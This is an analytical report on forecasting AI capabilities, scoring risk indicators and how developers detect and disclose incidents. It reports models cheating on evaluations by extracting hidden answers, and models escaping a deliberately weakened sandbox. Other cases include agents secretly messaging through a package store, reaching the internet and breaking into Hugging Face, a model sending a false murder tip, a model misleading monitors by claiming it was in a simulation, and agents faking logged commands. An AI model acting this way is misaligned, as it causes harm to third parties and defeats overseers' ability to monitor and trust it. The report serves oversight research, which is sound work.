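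METR, a research non-profit, used a more careful margin when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. Its best estimate of the model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR drew many plausible combinations of current horizon and growth rate from its data and projected each forward about six months, starting from an earlier date in case OpenAI had been using a similar model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. That is about five times the best estimate, compared with 2.8 times from growth alone at a four-month doubling time. METR judged that even 20 hours would be too little for the two dangers it was examining, a more than tenfold acceleration of AI research and models that survive on their own outside anyone's control.

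METR warned that its forecast assumed no breakthrough and that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. In March 2026 it evaluated Mythos Preview and estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. This did not contradict the forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models, but anyone who had used its figure of 13 hours 25 minutes as an upper limit for the whole industry would have been wrong within six months.

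### A jump on one measure and a trend on another

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with them. Between March and September 2026, the best score rose from almost zero to nearly two-thirds, while the ECI stayed close to its trend.

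| Date in 2026 | Best ARC-AGI-3 score, standard set-up | Best ECI score | ECI trend and 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 159.0 (156.2–163.5) |
| 24 July | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 163.7 (160.5–168.9) |
| 3 September | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | 165.3 (162.0–170.8) |

(Epoch fitted its trend to record-setting models up to June, so the March range is a description of the past rather than a forecast.)

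ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Before launching the test, ARC Prize guessed that models would keep needing more moves than people. With a set-up designed for it, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The guess was wrong, but it had no date or error range, so there is no agreed way to measure how surprising the result was.

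Part of the difference comes from how scores on a single test rise. Epoch AI describes the relation between its index and each benchmark as an S-curve. A test that is too hard for every model shows no progress for a while. Once models can solve some of it, the score can climb quickly even though general ability is rising at the same pace as before.

This can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Epoch's index gives them nearly the same score, 161.1 and 161.6 points, but they scored 7.8% and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. Either the games measure something that the index averages away, or the set-up suited one model better than the other.

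Other indexes leave the question open. On a rival composite index from Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra only matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though it needed about a third as much output text. Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI, mostly on unpublished tests, and *Epoch AI*, an online reference page, notes that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety documentation, Zvi Mowshowitz describes two lines on Anthropic's version, a long-term one and a higher one for the Mythos models, and says Opus 5 has now joined the higher line. So indexes of similar design can show a recent break with one set of tests and a steady trend with another.

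A forecast is most useful when it predicts a measure close to the danger in question. Someone worried about cyberattacks on hospitals would learn more from AISI's cyber tasks than from puzzle games or an average across all tests. The average is still useful because an unexpected rise in general ability is a reason to rerun the specific tests early.

Outsiders who track trends also tend to recognise a break late. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three measures, the best fit was two separate lines, with progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The fourth measure, a set of coding tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The analysis came out in April 2026,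 about 19 months after the first reasoning models. Epoch AI has also dated the change in its index to April 2024 and the change in METR's time horizons to October 2024, so even in hindsight the timing depends on the measure and the method. One surprising model may be an outlier, and it takes several more to establish a new trend, so a developer that waits for confirmation will already have released all of those models.

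### Tests that run out

A test can't detect a jump beyond its hardest task. In AISI's collection of cyber tasks, only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI can still calculate time horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than the 100 million it allows in its simulated network attacks. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate one.

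In June 2026 METR ran into a further problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it packed code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) reports three results, depending on how it counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
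|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice between failure and success had moved the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR considers none of the three new figures a robust measurement.

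It nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores are real evidence, although they came from the developer. The trend is weak support here, since the measurement was meant to test whether the model had departed from it.

Thresholds become hard to apply when models score near the maximum on the tests behind them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are fully saturated in this way, and that the company now relies on impressions. New, harder tests help, but testers have to run older models on them before they know what score to expect from a new model.

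### The same model on a different set-up

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the day of its release, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember. In the standard harness, which produced the lower score, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. The second harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

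TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On the same harness, Astra still scored far higher than Sol, but about 40% of the apparent rise came from switching harnesses.

Poor elicitation, meaning a set-up that fails to get a model's best performance, can also hide an ability for months. In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away a bad result, but ARC Prize's two scores for Astra later showed the same effect. Strands Agents, which makes a harness,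 claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%. If the claim is right, the ability that seemed to appear in September was available in July to anyone with suitable software.

Testers therefore need two kinds of measurement. To follow a trend, they should keep the set-up fixed, as AISI does with its token limit, because otherwise they can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better harness. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, they should use the strongest set-up they can build, because an attacker will do the same. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

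Safeguards can also distort the results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks, about 35% of which Fable 5 refused. Its safeguards wrongly flagged science questions as dangerous and handed the work to an older model partway through. Testers who didn't notice would have credited Fable with the older model's answers. Outsiders can avoid this if the developer gives them a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

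### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In the earlier example, a model with a true horizon of 20 hours that performed as if it had 5 would not trigger the precautions meant to start at 10.

Recent models show more awareness of being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card (the safety report published with a model) quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

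Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate may have fallen because Anthropic trained the model to respect its limits or because the model became better at spotting a trap, and it is impossible to tell which from these figures. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also draws on monitoring during training, records of internal use, outside tests and studies of the model's inner workings.

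METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

One check on sandbagging is to read a model's written reasoning. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it called its evidence weak. This check may be getting less reliable, because OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Testers can also compare a model's score with a stated forecast. METR was also reassured that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored about as well as expected. A score well below the forecast range should therefore prompt an investigation, just as a score above it would. This comparison catches only large shortfalls, so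 it would miss a model that held back just enough to stay on trend.

### Models in use before outsiders test them

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so tests of released models can understate what the best existing models can do. If a developer's internal model is three months ahead and horizons double every four months, its horizon is 1.7 times that of the newest released model. Outsiders would have to add those three months to the test interval when they set a safety margin, but they seldom know how large the lead is.

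This complicated a threshold decision in November 2026, when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerned an unreleased internal model, while Mythos 5.2 was a variant of a different model. METR had tested an early version of that different model, which was stronger at AI research than what Anthropic released. Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate makes Anthropic's decision hard to defend, though he says the internal model and Mythos 5.2 are reasonably close in ability rather than identical. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level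 earlier.

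## Turning indicators into an alarm

Usage monitors and capability tests produce many separate signs of danger, and somebody has to turn them into a decision. This takes five steps:

1. Choose indicators, which are measurable signs that tend to accompany the danger.
2. Put them on a common scale.
3. Combine them, giving more weight to the more informative ones.
4. Set the levels that count as alarms.
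5. Attach an action to each level.

The arithmetic is simple, but the numbers that go into it are hard to come by.

### Key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurement that stands in for a risk that is hard to measure directly. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that AI developers pair each one with a key control indicator, which measures how well precautions work. A developer would start from a risk tolerance, the most risk that society will accept. It would then map out the steps by which a model could cause the harm, and ask experts how much a given ability would raise the chance of each step.

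The result is an if-then rule. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, the tolerance is a 1% chance per year of economic damage above $500 million. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect the model at "security level 3" to stay within that tolerance, or halt development until it can. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such numerical links between a model's abilities and the resulting risk are still difficult to establish.

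The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has a similar structure. Signatories define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, and describe the precautions each tier requires. They must leave a safety margin, for example in case tests have understated the model's abilities, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. But their estimate of the risk can be as imprecise as "moderate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that fixing the tiers in advance stops a developer from relaxing its standards just before a release, although the developer still chooses how much risk to accept.

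Companies' own policies are often vague on this point. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many of their thresholds depend on words such as "severe" that two people could apply differently. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.)

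### Combining two signs

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to someone planning serious harm, so the odds are 1 to 999. The developer watches for two signs. Half of the dangerous accounts keep rewording requests the model has refused, but only 5% of harmless ones do, so this sign has a likelihood ratio of 50/5 = 10. The second sign is an anonymised internet connection, which appears in 40% of dangerous accounts and 5% of harmless ones, a ratio of 8.

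If the signs are independent of each other, both among dangerous accounts and among harmless ones, the developer can multiply the ratios. For an account that shows both:

odds = 1 × 10 × 8 to 999 = 80 to 999

probability = 80/(80 + 999) = 7.4%

A high number of refusals, used in place of the anonymised connection, would add little to what the developer already knew, because anyone who keeps rewording refused requests will collect refusals. If it added nothing, the probability would be 10/(10 + 999), or 1%. Multiplying by 8 anyway would overstate the probability more than sevenfold.

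Many scoring systems add points instead of multiplying ratios. The two methods give the same answer if each indicator's points are the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In base 10, rewording scores 1 point, the anonymised connection scores 0.9, and the starting odds contribute about -3. The total is -1.1, or odds of about 0.08 to 1, which is again a probability of 7.4%. A developer with enough confirmed cases can therefore measure the right weight for each indicator.

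The absence of a sign is also evidence. Half of the dangerous accounts do not reword refused requests, compared with 95% of harmless ones, so not rewording roughly halves the odds. In a million accounts, the numbers are:

| Signs present | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording and anonymised connection | 200 | 2,498 | 7.4% |
| Rewording only | 300 | 47,452 | 0.63% |
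| Anonymised connection only | 200 | 47,452 | 0.42% |
| Neither | 300 | 901,598 | 0.03% |

An alarm that requires both signs gives the most reliable warnings, but it misses 800 of the 1,000 dangerous accounts.

### How probable danger must be before someone acts

Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, F the cost of responding to a harmless case, and M the loss avoided by responding to a dangerous one. Responding wastes (1 - p)F on average and saves pM. It is worthwhile when

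pM > (1 - p)F,

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 200, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The alarm is worth having even if 199 of every 200 responses are unnecessary, because responding to the one real case prevents a loss of 200, while the unnecessary responses add up to a loss of 199. By this rule, the developer should respond to every account that rewords refused requests, but not to an account whose only indicator is an anonymised connection.

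The threshold is this low because the response is cheap. Harsher responses cost innocent customers more, so they need stronger evidence. When several responses are available, the developer should compare the extra cost of each step with the extra loss it avoids. The costs in this table are invented:

| Response | Cost if the account is harmless | Loss avoided if it is dangerous | Probability needed to go this far |
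|---|---|---|---|
| Run extra automated checks on the model's answers | 1 | 200 | 1/201 = 0.5% |
| Have a person review the account | 20 | 600 | 19/(19 + 400) = 4.5% |
| Suspend the account | 200 | 900 | 180/(180 + 300) = 37.5% |

An account with both signs has a 7.4% probability of being dangerous, so it goes to a reviewer. One that only rewords refused requests gets the automated checks. Neither step suspends the account, but the reviewer may find new evidence. Evidence at least 7.5 times as common in dangerous accounts as in harmless ones would raise the probability from 7.4% to at least the 37.5% needed for a suspension. A first response short of suspension therefore prevents some harm and gathers evidence for the next decision.

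The rule works less well for catastrophes, because nobody knows M to within a factor of ten. If M is 20,000 instead of 200, the threshold for the automated checks falls to 0.005%, which is lower than the probability for an account with neither sign, so the developer should run the checks on every account. That is reasonable for an inexpensive filter, and developers already scan every exchange. For a response such as human review, the same reasoning would require more reviewers than any company has.

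Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, are serious and definite enough to trigger a response at once without being scored, just as some diseases must always be reported.

### Alarm fatigue

The cost rule assumes that people respond equally well to every alarm, but people who receive many false alarms start to ignore alarms. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms from bedside equipment needed no clinical response. It linked patient deaths to staff silencing or ignoring alarms.

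A more sensitive alarm can therefore catch fewer cases. Suppose reviewers see only the accounts with both signs and recognise 90% of the dangerous ones, or 180 of 200. If the developer also sends them every account that rewords refused requests, they receive about 50,000 accounts, of which 500 are dangerous. If the tedium reduces their recognition rate to 30%, they find only 150.

Sidhu and colleagues expect it to become harder to balance sensitivity against reviewers' workload as AI systems and their monitors grow. A developer can partly address this by including reviewers' lost attention in F, which raises the threshold for human review without affecting automated checks. It can also measure that loss by adding known test cases to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

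### A scoring system and its first test

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a full scoring system for AI used by professionals such as doctors, lenders and lawyers. It is modelled on the work of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who linked cigarettes to lung cancer decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. The system is meant to link measurable features of AI advice to later harm without requiring an understanding of how the AI works inside.

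A language model acting as a judge turns each exchange into eight fields:

- what the expert asked, what the AI recommended, and the AI's reasons
- how much harm would follow if the recommendation were wrong
- how well the recommendation fits the applicable policy, and how well the evidence supports the reasons
- whether the expert contested the recommendation, and what the expert chose instead

The judge scores the harm, policy and evidence fields as high, medium or low. If the policy or evidence score is medium or low, the system prompts the expert to look again.

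The only test so far used 19 fictional rheumatology cases. Each case had three treatment plans, one each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists, and the judge scored all 57 plans twice. Its policy scores matched 84% of the time and its evidence scores 81%. On a measure of repeatability where 1 is perfect, these scores reached 0.83 and 0.77, above the 0.75 that Tempest-Walters counts as good. The harm scores matched 88% of the time but reached only 0.16 on that measure, because the judge put 52 of the 57 plans in the highest category, and most of the matches would therefore be expected by chance.

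These results show that the judge is fairly consistent with itself. Tempest-Walters leaves it to later work to test whether experts would give the same scores, whether the method works in other fields, and whether low scores precede harm. The last question matters most for a warning system, and counting how often experts override the AI can't settle it, because seeing a low score makes an expert more likely to object.

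A rough check against the published scores for each case suggests that the rule would raise many false alarms. In the first round of scoring, it would have flagged 31 of the 38 AI plans, but also 12 of the 19 written by the specialists. This is partly because the specialists gave brief reasons and drew on evidence outside the guideline that the judge had to use. Doctors who see a warning on most plans, including ones they would have written themselves, will probably stop reading the warnings.

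Even a successful version would not transfer easily to catastrophic misuse. Researchers can check the scores hospitals and banks use against records of what happened to patients and loans, but no such records exist for AI-assisted biological attacks.

The relationship between indicators and incidents can also differ between organisations. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) compares two indicators of how well an organisation controls its AI agents with its incident rate a month later, in a scenario without a governance programme. The correlation was about 0.6 for a medium-sized organisation and 0.4 for a small one, but almost -0.5 for a large one, where incidents levelled off while the indicators kept rising. An alarm tuned on the medium-sized organisation would have tended to go off in the large one when the next month's incident rate was lower.

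### Invented weights

When developers have no confirmed cases from which to measure likelihood ratios, they have to guess the weights, and their guesses can decide the result. Stelling and colleagues weight four parts of a safety policy equally, which puts Anthropic first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. If the parts on identifying and analysing risks counted double, OpenAI would lead with 32% to Anthropic's 31%. The choice of what to measure can matter even more. Stelling and colleagues score only published safety policies and give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A broader assessment by AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but gave Meta 5%.

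Averages can also hide a single alarming sign. If nine indicators score 0 out of 10 and the tenth scores 10, the average is 1. Taking the highest score instead avoids this but ignores how several lower scores can add up. Gomez and colleagues ran into that problem with the chatbot and Grok cases. These cases reached level 3 out of 5 in several categories of harm, and the scale had no way to add those levels up.

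Guessed weights may still be better than none, especially if the developer writes them down and tries other plausible values. The exact weights matter little if an account triggers an alarm under nearly all of those values, but a person should review the evidence if the alarm depends on one disputed weight.

### Indicators that people have a reason to manipulate

An indicator can stop working once something depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this about monetary policy in 1975, and it applies to both attackers and developers in AI. Attackers who learn that rewording refused requests attracts attention will open a new account after each refusal. A developer that must stop when its model scores 60% on a hacking test has a reason to run the test with a weaker set-up or choose a different test.

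A developer can also change or remove a threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft safety policy contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final policy, published in August, omitted them. An outsider relying on those thresholds would have lost the alarm just when it should have sounded, though this doesn't establish why xAI removed them. The Code makes such changes easier to spot, because signatories must record how and why they change their policies and give the European AI Office the full text.

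It also helps to use several indicators that are hard to manipulate at the same time. For example, an attacker can easily stop rewording requests but still needs the model's help with the attack itself.

### Tolerance limits for continuing harms

Gomez and colleagues propose raising an alarm for ongoing harms only when the rate departs from a baseline. They suggest three triggers: a sudden spike, a sustained rise over a set period, and a rate that crosses a fixed limit.

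A developer needs more than one of these alarms. Suppose the share of users who show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week, 0.07% in the earlier example, grows by 5% every quarter. An alarm set to detect a 10% rise from one quarter to the next would never sound, though the rate would double in about three and a half years. A fixed limit of 0.08% would catch the rise in the third quarter. But that limit would miss a jump from 0.04% to 0.079% in one quarter, which the first alarm would catch.

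The limit also has to allow for chance. If the developer checks a random sample of 100,000 users, it should expect 70 cases at the baseline rate, and chance alone will push the count above 80 about one time in ten. With a sample of a million, the same limit would be 800 cases, and a false alarm would be very rare.

Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations that illustrates the need for continuous measurement. Fewer than one interaction in 1,000 had severe potential for "disempowerment", which roughly means undermining a user's own judgement, but the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. A trigger for sustained rises is meant to detect this kind of trend.

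A limit based on the current rate also makes the current amount of harm the baseline. If 500,000 people a week are in crisis when monitoring starts, the alarm won't go off unless that number rises. Regulators would need a separate target for reducing the harm. They could also set stricter limits for children and for people who are already ill, since the same chatbot answer can harm them more. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but Gomez and colleagues note that this information is not used to assess how severe an incident is.

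### After-harm reporting and risk-indicator monitoring compared

| | After-harm reporting | Risk-indicator monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | None for the first victim; it can protect later ones | Hours to months, if the sign comes before the harm and someone acts on it |
| Unforeseen harms | Good, if someone notices the harm and suspects AI | Poor, because designers mostly choose signs of harms they have thought of |
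| False alarms | Fewer, though reports may be duplicates or blame AI wrongly | Many when the harm is rare, unless several independent signs agree |
| Ease of manipulation | Companies can keep quiet, but can't easily silence outside victims | Attackers can avoid known signs; developers can choose lenient tests and thresholds |
| Evidence of performance | Long records in medicine and aviation, which show heavy under-reporting; little for AI | Error rates for some classifiers and tests; almost no evidence that scores predict real harm |
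| Cost | Cheap to collect and expensive to investigate; somebody has already suffered | Computing, testers and reviewers, plus lost privacy and wrongly refused requests |

Few methods work better than after-harm reporting for common harms, because each report can help protect the next person. Indicators are most needed for rare catastrophes, but developers have the fewest cases of these to check their indicators against.

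### What reports and indicators supply to each other

Reports provide the confirmed cases a developer needs to measure likelihood ratios. Suppose police and victims identify 40 accounts that took part in crimes, and the developer finds in its logs that 20 of them had reworded refused requests beforehand. If 5% of ordinary accounts do the same, the estimated ratio is 10, with a 95% range of about 7 to 13. With only four confirmed accounts, two of which showed the sign, the estimate would still be 10, but the range would run from about 1.4, at which the sign would be almost worthless, to 19.

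These cases have to come from outside the monitoring system. If the developer had found all 40 accounts by looking for reworded requests, all 40 would show that sign, and the sign would seem far more sensitive than it is. So even a company with excellent monitoring needs reports from victims and police.

Near misses and staged attacks are the best substitutes for real cases when a harm has never happened. They are weaker evidence, because people hired to attack a system may not behave like real attackers.

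Indicators show where to look for events that nobody has reported. In the example of a million accounts, an investigator would find about 74 dangerous accounts by reviewing 1,000 with both signs, but would probably find none by reviewing 1,000 with neither. Yet 300 of the dangerous accounts have neither sign, so the developer should spend a little of its effort on random checks of that group. Whatever it finds there could suggest a new indicator.

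A single report can start the same process. Once the police tell the developer about the man who attacked the hospital, it can search its records for other accounts that behaved like his and warn their likely victims. This works only if the records still exist. The Code says that evidence about a serious incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of it, so it calls on developers to document relevant information beforehand. The man's conversations began on 10 April and the police told the developer on 15 June, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs left from the weeks before the attack.

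## When the developer is also the monitor

Most of the evidence that a model has misbehaved is in its developer's logs. The developer decides how hard to search those logs and whom to tell about anything it finds. An incident can therefore stay hidden because the developer can't detect it, has little reason to look for it, or prefers not to disclose it. These problems need different remedies. Better monitoring can uncover more incidents, but the developer may still keep the results to itself. A strict disclosure law could require the developer to report them, but only after someone has noticed the incident.

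Developers are still the obvious people to do much of this work, because they have the logs and know how to read them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack from outside the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and had to question nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data it gave them. Developers can also shut down their own agents, which outsiders can't do.

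### Six cases and their dates

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police and announced it on 16 July, blaming an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose it was. Four days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. In the other cases below, published accounts don't mention any victim noticing before the developer did. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

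| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told the victim | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Less than a day |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 44–74 days | 10–40 days |
| Claude models broke into three organisations during hacking tests | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 3–4 months for the earliest | 3 days |
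| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a hacking test | January | August | No date published | 6–8 months | Unknown |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Claude models sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | About 13 months for most | 1–2 weeks |

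The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and those for the three organisations come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the January case in a later assessment. The Philadelphia dates come from a police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. For the Medicare portal, The Straits Times dates the discovery to August and the notice to September. The 2025 date for most of the visa applications is less certain because it comes from a partisan outlet, PJ Media, whose *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) attributes it to a State Department official.

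Every discovery date in the table comes from the developer, even where the police or a newspaper repeats it. A company that wanted to seem quick to report an incident could date its discovery from the day it confirmed the incident instead of the day a monitor first flagged it. This would shorten the notification lag and lengthen the detection lag by the same number of days. Nothing suggests that either company did this, but outsiders can't check.

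In most of these cases, developers took longer to discover the incident than to report it once they knew. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". Of the 81 days, 72 passed before Anthropic found the tip. If Anthropic had called the police the day it found the tip, they would have heard on 28 September instead of 7 October.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the breach during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, so nobody was looking for it for about the first 32 of the 84 days. OpenAI took another 12 to 42 days to find it, depending on the date in August, and the remaining 10 to 40 to tell the Australian government. The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks allows seven days to detect an outbreak and one to notify. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face is the only known lag in the table that falls within those limits.

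### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. It trains and tests agents in closed environments, where they can fetch software packages from an internal store. In May, agents began using that store as a message board. Late that month, some of them exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

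On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about probing of the research network. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked the store offline, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

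OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents reached the internet again through another flaw, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. Responders had found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed when the company rebuilt the store.

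The tools raised alarms, but OpenAI missed the signs or did not act on them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Poor visibility therefore explains little of this failure. Some of the signs are clearer in hindsight. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so a network scan during a run was weak evidence of anything unusual. Secret contact between agents that were supposed to be isolated was much stronger evidence.

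OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm about it is false. This will interrupt some harmless work, but it makes a wrong guess about an alarm much less dangerous.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company made this claim when it already knew what to look for, and the outside investigation did not cover its planned fixes.

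Anthropic tested its monitors against its own past incidents, with mixed results. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed this, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this as true. Anthropic says that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch such behaviour.

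Agents can also tamper with the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the fakes they found were small trials and easy to spot. More skilful tampering would be harder to find, so a developer can't assume that its transcripts are accurate.

### What developers look for

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It found the three break-ins the next day. Evidence of the earliest had been in its records since April, so most of the delay in finding it was because nobody had looked.

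The first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, and then found the January break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic later looked for milder cases, and according to its explanation, quoted by PJ Media, this wider review found most of the ones the company reported in October.

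Finding all four known incidents is limited evidence that the search would catch others. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about those four when it designed the search. And since the reviewer was a Claude model, it may have accepted the same excuses that misled the monitor in the PyPI case.

What a reviewer finds also depends on what the developer tells them to look for. Anthropic had instructed the model that sent the false tip not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive. But the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports. A search for violations of these instructions could easily have missed the tip, while a search for any message sent to a real organisation would have caught it.

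OpenAI's review was even larger. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said the review involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. If even a hundredth of that data was text, one person would need more than 600,000 years to read it, so the review had to rely partly on AI.

Searches like these cost money, and a thorough one turns up incidents that embarrass the company. As the earlier calculation about reporting showed, a company may do better by not looking. Anthropic deserves credit for its July review, since the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. But the review began only after a rival's announcement, when customers and officials were likely to start asking other developers whether they had similar problems.

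### What developers tell, and when

The 50 petabytes help explain why OpenAI didn't find the Medicare breach until August, but not why it waited until 10 September to tell anyone. It then emailed a public mailbox. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and the method, and Lehane conceded that the company should have been much faster.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. By then Hugging Face had called the police and disclosed the incident publicly, and its evidence included the address of OpenAI's package store, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its involvement secret for long. The contrast with the Medicare case is consistent with companies reporting faster when exposure is likely. But Anthropic told two unsuspecting organisations within three days, so the risk of exposure isn't the only influence.

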